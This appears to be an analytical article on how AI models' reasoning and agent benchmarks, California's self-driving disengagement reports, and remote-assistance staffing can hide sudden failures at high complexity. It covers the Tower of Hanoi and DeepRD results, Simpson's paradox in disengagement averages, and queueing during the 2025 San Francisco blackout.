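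The criticism of River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues cut the larger cases from a later version. Most models already failed with three pairs, so the collapse remains without those cases. The output limit explains less, because by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, which looks more like a mistake than an answer cut short.

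A model may be able to write a correct program for a procedure but fail to carry it out unaided by listing the moves. Both abilities matter to a buyer. An agent that can run code can leave the bookkeeping to a program, so it may reach its cliff at much higher complexity than the same model working in text alone.

Ordinary compounding of errors across moves seems too weak to explain the collapse in Tower of Hanoi. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) explains puzzle difficulty by such compounding, with solution length growing at a different rate in each puzzle. Every added disk roughly doubles the moves in Tower of Hanoi, so success should fall steeply as disks are added even if each move is equally reliable. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If that means 95%, the same reliability per move predicts 66% success with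 eight disks, which take 255 moves. Instead, almost none of the eight-disk solutions it tried in its working were correct.

A large state can't explain the collapse either, since eight disks have only eight positions to track. Solution length doesn't explain the difference between puzzles, because the same model that managed 31 moves in Tower of Hanoi could not complete the 11 moves of a three-pair River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. If so, River Crossing would be an example of a task outside the training range. Lawsen points out that each move in Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while other puzzles offer many possible moves at every turn.

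One of Apple's follow-up checks shows that a measured threshold can depend heavily on a single software setting. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and critics had blamed the collapse on unlucky picks in long answers. Apple turned off the randomness and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks, so luck was not the main cause. In Blocks World, however, the model collapsed at 4 blocks with the randomness off and at 30 with it on.

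### DeepRD and how often real problems are that hard

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRD, a dataset of 2,220 problems designed to avoid exponentially long answers. In one version, a model gets a list of one-way links between numbered points and has to find a path from one point to another. In the other, each link becomes a sentence of the form "if A, then B", and the model has to give the next step in a proof.

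It measures difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of searching outward from the start needed to be sure of the right first step. A single corridor of any length has a lookahead of 1 because there is only one way to go. If two corridors leave the start and both continue for 50 junctions before one reaches the goal, the lookahead is 50.

On the hard part of NLGraph, an existing benchmark of path problems, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%. Each graph has at least 26 points, but the points are so densely linked that the average lookahead is below 2. The benchmark therefore barely tested lookahead, the kind of difficulty that later caused failure.

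On DeepRD, every model's accuracy eventually fell to zero on the path problems. The reasoning models' accuracy fell at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when more links led out of the starting point. OpenAI's larger o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two links out of the start and zero with more. Each combination of lookahead and links had only ten problems, so a score of zero is consistent with a true accuracy of up to 28%.

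Accuracy fell earlier on the proofs, starting at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It then levelled off near 50% with two possible next steps and near 25% with four, which is what guessing would produce. A tester who did not know the guessing rate could mistake that plateau for graceful degradation.

Output limits did not cause the failures. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked why each answer had ended and found that the reasoning models rarely reached the limit. These models also wrote less as lookahead grew, as Shojaee and colleagues had seen.

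Models seem to have trouble finding the right link in a long, jumbled list, and greater lookahead makes the list longer. They did almost perfectly when the links appeared in the order of travel. They also failed on very long single corridors, where there are no branches to search, so poor searching may not be the main cause either. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 answers in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, and in 15 of them it had overlooked a link partway along the route.

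They then measured how often real problems are this deep by treating pairs of points in large real networks, such as knowledge graphs and citation records, as path problems. In a graph of encyclopedia facts and in a pool of 24 other datasets, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. About one random pair in a hundred therefore needs a lookahead at or beyond the point where performance starts to fall. A service that answered 10,000 such questions a day would get around a hundred of these daily, but a test on fifty random questions would probably include none.

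In tests by Rameshkumar and colleagues, models' accuracy on proofs collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. In NaturalProofs, a collection of real mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32. If one line is as hard as one step of lookahead, as the researchers' comparison assumes, accuracy collapses roughly between the median and the 75th percentile. This casts doubt, for proofs, on their conclusion that most real cases are within the models' reach and a long tail is not. When they planted an error in real proofs and asked models to find it, accuracy also dropped sharply as the proofs got longer, though the models sometimes reported errors in unaltered proofs too.

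These percentiles describe the data, and users may ask very different questions. For example, someone looking up a drug interaction doesn't pick two points at random. The thresholds are also for models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models can probably solve a larger share of real problems.

### Acting one step at a time

If agents fail because they lose track of the state, showing them the true state after every move should help. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Tower of Hanoi. A model either wrote out the whole solution at once or moved one disk at a time, using a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position.

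Performance collapsed with fewer disks for the models that moved one disk at a time. They kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated the same moves from there, even though they had a full history of the game. With eight disks, they reused an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

The agent could see the disks, so lost state cannot fully explain failure on this puzzle. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing out a full solution can draw on solutions it met in training, and that it loses this help when it acts one step at a time. They tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning and with a single run per condition, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Even so, a buyer should not assume that a model's score on written puzzles carries over when it acts through tools.

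### Gradual declines in office tasks

Agents doing office work have shown gentler declines. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 such tasks. As noted earlier, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 82.3 at one turn to 51.2 at seven. A new turn begins whenever a tool call depends on the result of an earlier one. The number of available tools mattered less, with the model's score falling from 78.2 with one tool to 62.3 with seven.

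A task counts as correct only if both the answer and the tool calls are right, so the score is close to a success rate. If every turn were as reliable as a one-turn task, the geometric law would predict a score of about 26 at seven turns, half of what the agent achieved. Opus 4.5 therefore declined less over several turns than this law predicts, whereas Mittal's agents declined more.

The benchmark provides little evidence about longer tasks. Its tasks average two turns, and most need no more than three, so the seven-turn score probably rests on few tasks. The tasks also involve far fewer facts than the puzzles that Haiku 4.5 failed. Performance could decline gradually from one turn to seven and still drop sharply at twenty.

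Nearly half of Opus 4.5's failures involved leaving out a necessary call, while only about 1% came from making calls in the wrong order. Naik and colleagues added a second model that checked each call before it ran. This turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and caused only 2 failures among the 429 tasks the agent had originally completed.

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with many more tools, over 300 in all. Its 47 tasks take place in simulated apps for shopping, messaging, flights and other purposes, and the hardest need more than 60 tool calls. Gemini 3 Flash did best, fully completing 55% of tasks, while people using the same tools completed 94%.

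Li and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant tools from none to the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse with more than 300 tools to choose from. The newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, were mostly unaffected across the tested range.

Automatically filtering the tool list made performance worse. When software showed Gemini 3 Flash only the 30 tools that best matched the request, its success rate fell from 55% to 13%. It succeeded 28% of the time with 60 tools and 37% when it could search for tools as it worked. A shorter list can leave out tools the agent needs, because many tasks depend on tools that the request doesn't mention or imply, such as one that unblocks a contact before a message can be sent.

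The most common failure in *ComplexMCP* was that agents assumed they were starting with a clean slate. In one case, a shopping cart already held a banana from an earlier session, and the agent added the requested items and paid for everything without checking the cart. The failure had little to do with the amount of state, as the agent in this case had only one extra fact to discover. A tester who always starts from an empty cart would miss this failure at every level of complexity.

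### Newer models

Most of the thresholds in this section are for models from 2024 and 2025. In April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reported rapid drops in a newer group of six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On its nine scalable puzzles, accuracy often fell by more than 50% past the threshold, and models that did well on one kind of puzzle did not necessarily do well on another.

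The most direct evidence on late-2026 models comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026). Its benchmark, StateBench, tests whether a model can work out the final state after a long series of updates. The problems are grouped by the mathematical structure of the updates. In the easiest class, a state never returns once it has changed, like a seal that has been broken. Harder classes include switches that flip back and forth, and the hardest include repeated shuffles of several objects, where missing a single update can change the final answer.

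Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the two easier classes, but their accuracy on the two harder ones fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. The failure therefore persists, but it now depends on the kind of update as well as the input length. These results don't show how suddenly accuracy falls within that range. A short program could track any of these sequences without error, so an agent that can run code can avoid the problem if it recognises the need to.

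StateBench presents each problem in six formats, and the wording also strongly affected the scores of models without special training. A tester who used only one format could conclude that performance drops at a much lower level of complexity than it does.

More items do not always make each step harder for a recent model. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (September 2026) describes a game in which one player asks questions to identify an article among N, with larger sets needing more rounds. Models lost more games as N grew because errors compounded over the additional rounds. But Claude Opus 5 was just as good at telling the articles apart in large sets as in small ones. Most of its losses came from wrong answers to the questions. It gave a wrong answer in five of eight games with only 16 articles, while five other leading models gave none in 40 games.

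## What self-driving disengagement records show

Benchmark testers choose the complexity of each run, but a self-driving car's record on public roads mixes easy miles with hard ones. The best-known records come from California, whose Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published yearly counts of disengagements for about a decade. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public, and added that the companies questioned their value.

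### Who filed the reports and what counted

California required every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads to report its disengagements each year. Under the old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, an event counted as a disengagement if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over immediately. In a car without a driver, it counted if safety required someone to switch the system off.

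For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, who or what initiated the disengagement, and the cause in plain language, including whether weather, traffic or construction contributed. It also reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that companies did not have to report driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They also did not have to report disengagements in commercial service, which needs a separate deployment permit. Commercial service accounts for most of the driving done by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo covered 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), but only about 3.3 million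 test miles in the latest reporting year.

### The figures for December 2024 to November 2025

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California that year, 4.192 million of them without a driver. Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders* reports 4,498,066 miles for the previous year, of which 552,895 were driverless. The driverless share rose from 12% to nearly half. Driverless cars have no test driver to take over, so an average that pools both kinds of testing isn't directly comparable from year to year.

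The company figures below come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that opposes a ballot measure backed by Uber, and Nuro is Uber's robotaxi partner. The group cites the DMV's data and divided the numbers correctly.

| Company and reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
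| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

The DMV's announcement gives only the statewide total, so it doesn't confirm each company's figures. The three companies' miles for 2025 add up to 4.7 million, which is within that total. That sum is also close to the miles driven with a safety driver, so the table may leave out driverless testing.

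Nuro's disengagements per mile roughly tripled. If the disengagements were independent events, the 95% interval for the increase is 2.5 to 4 times, so chance can't explain it. Consumer Watchdog treats the rise as evidence that the technology is not ready, but moving the tests to harder roads could also have caused it. The DMV also warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

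### How an average hides a cliff

Suppose that a car fails once in 50,000 miles on easy roads and once in 500 miles on dense city streets. Over a 200-mile working day, it would get through without a failure 99.6% of the time on easy roads but only 67% of the time on dense streets. If the failure rate jumps at a certain density of traffic, the car has a cliff there. Its fleet average depends on how many of its miles are dense:

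| Share of dense miles | Average miles per failure | Share of failures on dense miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 0% |
| 1% | about 25,000 | 50% |
| 10% | about 4,600 | 92% |
| 50% | about 990 | 99% |
| 100% | 500 | 100% |

When dense miles make up 1% of the total, the average of 25,000 miles between disengagements looks respectable and does not show that the car fails a hundred times as often on some streets. If the company then raises the dense share to 10%, the average drops to about 4,600 miles, although the car has not changed. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that the software had become five times worse.

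These invented failure rates can also reproduce Nuro's figures. A car with these rates would average 2,044 miles per failure if 24% of its miles were dense, and 646 if 77% were. A change of roads alone could therefore explain the difference, though these percentages are not estimates of where Nuro drove.

The opposite mistake, taking a worse car for a better one, is more dangerous. Suppose an update makes the car fail twice as often on every kind of road, and in the same year the company cuts the share of its miles driven in dense areas from 10% to 2%. Average miles per failure rises from about 4,600 to about 8,400. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

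### Telling a worse car from harder roads

The average number of failures per mile is a weighted sum:

average rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Here s₁ is the share of miles driven in the first kind of condition, f₁ is the failure rate per mile in that condition, and so on. A worse car has higher values of f, while harder roads shift the shares s towards conditions where f is already high. To tell a worse car from harder roads, an analyst needs the number of failures and miles in each condition. They can then compare f₁ with last year's f₁, or recalculate both years' averages using the same shares.

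California's reports gave the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, a gap that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists among the data's limits. If 80 of a company's 100 disengagements happened on city streets, readers can't tell whether those streets are dangerous for its cars or the cars simply do 80% of their driving there.

If a company kept some cars in a city centre and others on suburban roads all month, an analyst could use each car's monthly mileage to compare the two groups. But the reports didn't include such assignments, and most cars probably drove on several kinds of road.

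Even complete figures by road type could miss a cliff. A street may be quiet at 6 a.m. and packed at 6 p.m., and averaging the two hides the difference in failure rates, just as a fleet average does. Locating a cliff would require counts of failures and miles at several levels of traffic, along with the software version, since an update can change how the failure rate varies with traffic. Alternatively, a company could drive the same routes before and after each update, which keeps the mix of driving conditions roughly constant.

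### Who decides what counts

The Robot Report noted in its account of the 2023 figures that each company was left to decide what counted as a disengagement. A company that reports every time a nervous driver takes over will look worse than one that reports only the takeovers it considers necessary, even if their cars are equally good. A company's figures can also shift over time if it changes the threshold at which its software hands back control.

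Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that companies train test drivers to take over early, whenever they feel uncomfortable. Waymo therefore replayed such events in simulation to see what the car would have done. In some replays the car had no problem, in others it made an awkward but harmless manoeuvre, and in others it collided with something. Software also often disengages as a precaution when one of its internal checks fails, even if it could have handled the fault while driving on.

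Disengagement counts depend partly on when drivers choose to take over, which makes a cliff hard to measure. If drivers take over sooner in heavy traffic because it makes them nervous, disengagements will rise with traffic density even if the car copes equally well everywhere. If drivers learn to trust a car that has driven well for months, they may let it continue into situations it can't handle, and the number of disengagements will stay low.

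*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports an earlier finding that disengagements initiated by the cars had become less frequent while the rate of manual ones remained high. It interprets this as a continuing lack of trust in the technology. The drivers may instead have been catching mistakes the software couldn't detect, in which case the manual disengagements would be more informative.

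Some failures have nothing to do with the surroundings. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the State Assembly's account, tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to indicate that the car was not where it should be. The same fault could have occurred on an empty road, so it would be misleading to attribute the failure to the type of street.

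Companies also choose where to test. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) cites early research in which self-driving cars drove in generally less demanding conditions than people do, for example by avoiding snowy areas. Every system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is meant to operate in, and a careful company extends that domain gradually for safety. But a cliff just outside the domain will not appear in the records until the company starts driving in those conditions.

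### Crashes by light, weather and manoeuvre

Researchers have tried to learn more by sorting the individual events. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that the DMV set no standard list of causes for disengagements, so each team made its own. Crash reports contain more detail, but crashes are much rarer.

The simplest studies count crashes in each condition. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, looked at the first twelve crashes reported in California. All happened at low speed near intersections on city streets, and the self-driving car was at fault in only one. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) covers 145 crashes in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022, in which the car was driving itself or had disengaged just before impact. About 93% happened on dry roads with no unusual conditions, and under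 3% on wet ones. San Francisco's roads are dry most of the time, so these percentages can't show whether rain makes a crash more likely.

The studies also disagree on how often a disengagement comes before a crash. In the San Francisco data, 18% of the cars had disengaged just before impact, judging by the written descriptions. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) instead matched crash reports to disengagement reports by date, manufacturer and vehicle type, and found a share of about 35%. The two studies cover different crashes, but their different methods could explain much of the gap.

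Abdel-Aty and Ding used a stronger design. They matched each of 548 crashes involving self-driving cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar location, controlling for the day of the week and time of day. They compared the conditions of the crashes using odds ratios. The odds of a condition are the share of crashes that happened in it divided by the share that did not. An odds ratio above 1 means that the condition was more common in the self-driving cars' crashes than in the human drivers'.

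| Condition or crash type | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rear-end crash | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Going straight ahead | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.50 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that self-driving cars crash 5.25 times as often as human drivers at dawn and dusk. Their design can't support that, because it compares crashes with other crashes and not with miles driven. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 5 of them at dusk, while self-driving cars have 20 over the same distance, 4 of them at dusk. The odds ratio for dusk is then 4.75 (4/16 divided by 5/95), even though the self-driving cars have fewer crashes at dusk.

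The dusk result also depends heavily on the matching. In the full data, which include driver-assistance systems as well as self-driving cars, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 4.9% of the human drivers' happened at dawn or dusk. Crashes matched by time of day mostly happened in similar light, so the estimate probably rests on a small number of crashes, which would explain its wide interval.

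Work zones and the scenes of earlier incidents seem to be another weak spot, mainly for driver-assistance systems. Driver-assistance and self-driving vehicles together had about 5% of their crashes there, compared with 1.3% for human drivers. The share for driver-assistance systems was about 7.5 percentage points higher than for self-driving cars, which leaves self-driving cars at around 1.4%, much the same as human drivers.

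He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, studied near misses as well as crashes, using records of emergency braking by driverless taxis in China. They also used data on the severity of Californian crashes and a survey of road users. The risk factors across the three sources included weekdays, roads with several lanes and adverse environments. Taxis may drive more on weekdays, and this list, like the others, doesn't account for the amount of driving in each condition.

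These studies suggest testing situations such as turns, where a car has to predict what several other road users will do. None of the studies measures a failure rate at increasing levels of difficulty, so they can't show whether the risk rises gradually or suddenly.

### How many miles it takes to show safety

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, is a RAND Corporation report on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. The US death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, according to the 3/n rule for failure-free tests. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

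Even then, the company would know only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate it to within 20%, the company would need to record about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are only slightly safer than people would take even more, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that some goals could require hundreds of billions of miles.

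Measuring common events takes far less driving. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite the calculation's figure of 382 crashes of any kind per 100 million miles. At that rate, fewer than 800,000 crash-free miles would be enough. Large fleets have therefore already driven enough to show a difference in crashes, even if not yet in deaths.

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and cliffs violate that assumption. To make the same claim about dense streets alone, a company needs 275 million miles on dense streets. If only 1% of its driving is on such streets, it needs 27.5 billion miles in total. Strictly, each software update also restarts the count, because a different system drove the earlier miles. Deliberately testing the rare conditions is therefore a much faster way to find a cliff than driving more of the same mixture.

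### What California changed in 2026

The California DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for the change, partly to avoid reporting so many minor events. The old definition covered only failures and takeovers that safety required, so the DMV's description of the reports is further evidence that companies applied the definition differently.

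The replacement is a report of each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text, defines this as a malfunction that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is degraded. A company must report each case in which a test driver takes over in response to such a failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without the takeover.

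These duties took effect 120 days after the rules did. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports, while the new crash reports were due immediately. The last published disengagement figures end in November 2025, so the public record of failures during testing seems to have a gap of about nine months.

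What a company must report now depends on its permit:

| Type of operation | System failures | Immobilisations | Hard braking | Crashes and miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing without a driver | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial driverless service | No | Yes | No | Yes |

An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when a person drives or retrieves the car. The DMV previously learned of these from news reports and social media, including those during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 (see next section).

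The new data are better for finding where failures happen. Each system failure comes with a date, a time and coordinates precise to about 11 metres, so an analyst could look up the type of road, the usual traffic and the weather. Companies must also choose a cause from a fixed list that includes weather, traffic conditions and construction. A cluster of failures at a few busy junctions would be visible within months.

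But the new rules still don't require companies to break down miles by driving condition. Companies report the distance each test car drives, split only between testing with and without a driver. The cluster could therefore mean that the cars fail often at those junctions or that they drive through them often. A breakdown of miles by road type and hour would make it much easier to tell which, and the companies already have the data to produce one.

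The new definition could also exclude some of the failures that matter most here. If a car misjudges a crowded junction while all its components work normally, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition's mention of degraded performance may cover such cases, but the company is the first to judge whether it does. Hard-braking reports cover only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, which excludes many of the dense city streets where a cliff is most likely.

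The rules now let the DMV respond to a failure tied to one condition by limiting where, how fast or in what weather a fleet drives, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit (California DMV, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, after some had driven into an active construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area (Walford, 2026, in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*).

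Four months earlier, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found that Waymo's cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, as Walford (2026) reported in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*. Both findings can be right, because construction closures make up a tiny share of all miles and barely affect the average. The new reports don't include how many closures the cars handled correctly, which the DMV would need to know to calculate how often they fail at them.

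## When human backup is overloaded

Failure rates per mile treat each car as a separate risk, but the cars in a driverless fleet also depend on the same small staff. When a car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote assistance agent, who looks through the car's cameras and gives advice or confirms a plan, while the software still does the driving. One agent can support dozens of cars if their requests come at different times. If something causes hundreds of cars to send requests within the same hour, the fleet can fail abruptly even though each car works as designed.

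### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns crossing. Sometimes the car also asks a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

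This timeline combines Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service, with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for five hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
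| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, about two per car. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops.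 Long waits were still common, with one for every four or five dark signals crossed.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The passenger line was busy too. Transport Topics (2025) describes a rider who gave up after about three minutes and walked. The city acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the harm caused by stalled cars from that caused by the blackout.

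### Why waits grow so suddenly

Suppose that one operator answers requests that arrive at random. Measure time in units of the average time one request takes, and let u be the share of the operator's capacity in use. The mean wait before the operator starts on a new request is

W = u / (1 − u)

A new request has to wait for all the requests ahead of it, each of which takes one unit on average. W is therefore equal to the average number of requests already waiting or in progress. That number is also the arrival rate, u, multiplied by the average time a request spends in the system, W + 1. So W = u(W + 1), which rearranges to the formula. (Strictly, the time per request must follow an exponential distribution. If every request took exactly the same time, the waits would be half as long.)

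The last column of this table applies the standard formula for a shared queue, Erlang C, to a pool of 70 operators.

| Share of capacity in use | Mean wait, one operator | Mean wait, 70 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | almost 0 |
| 80% | 4 | under 0.01 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.3 |
| Above 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

These figures are illustrative and are not Waymo's. If each request takes 20 seconds, a car served by a single operator waits three minutes on average when the operator is at 90% of capacity, and over six minutes at 95%. The large pool handles random bunches of requests far better because an operator is nearly always about to become free. But it also gives less warning of overload. At 95% of capacity, its average wait is only about three seconds, yet a 10% rise in demand would exceed its capacity.

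When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the backlog keeps growing. A team that can answer 1,000 requests an hour but receives 1,300 is 300 behind after one hour, and the next car waits 18 minutes. If demand then drops to 900 an hour, the team needs three more hours to catch up. This may be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service, although many cars were also still returning through jammed streets.

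A team of agents that is more than large enough for independent requests can be far too small when requests share a cause. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 30 cars need one at once, and the number almost never goes above 50, so 70 agents are plenty. If a blackout causes 829 of those cars to need an agent 10% of the time, they alone will need about 83 agents on average.

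Stalled cars can then add to the demand for human help by blocking other cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have to free particular cars first. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

### What companies disclose about staffing

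Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, which works out to about 34 rides per hour of agent duty. The typical one-way network delay was 150 milliseconds to agents in the US and 250 milliseconds to agents abroad.

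Senator Edward Markey had asked seven companies about their remote assistance that month. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with a letter from the self-driving truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo replied that its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car settles most questions itself before an agent responds. An average like this can hide an evening of long delays. If one request in a thousand waits 20 minutes and the rest wait five seconds, the average is still about six seconds.

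All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Without that number, nobody outside a company can calculate u. The report gives more attention to network delay, but a delay of a quarter of a second adds little when a car has already waited in a queue for several minutes.

The replies also describe what happens when help is slow. Aurora's trucks are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more staff or reduce the number of robotaxis available. That keeps u down in an ordinary busy period but does little for cars already among the dark signals.

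### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

The largest comparable stoppage of 2026 happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road (The Express Tribune, 2026, citing Reuters). Police blamed a "system failure". Some cars stopped in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides (Tech Brew, 2026). Robotaxi fleets typically share cloud systems for routing, navigation and remote assistance (Tech Brew, 2026).

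A commentary published a hundred days later, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop. Several vehicles rear-ended the stopped cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Baidu had not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, the cars all lost the same connection at once and stopped without a queue having to build up first. The queue formed afterwards, and one passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times to get through (凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)).

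China then suspended new permits for driverless cars and stopped companies from expanding their fleets (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). It had resumed issuing permits by July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly on quieter roads outside the centre.

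San Francisco had another stoppage on 4 July 2026, when more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. Waymo's cars had run out of charge that weekend, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026), so better handling of dark signals would not have prevented the stoppage.

### Was stopping the safe response?

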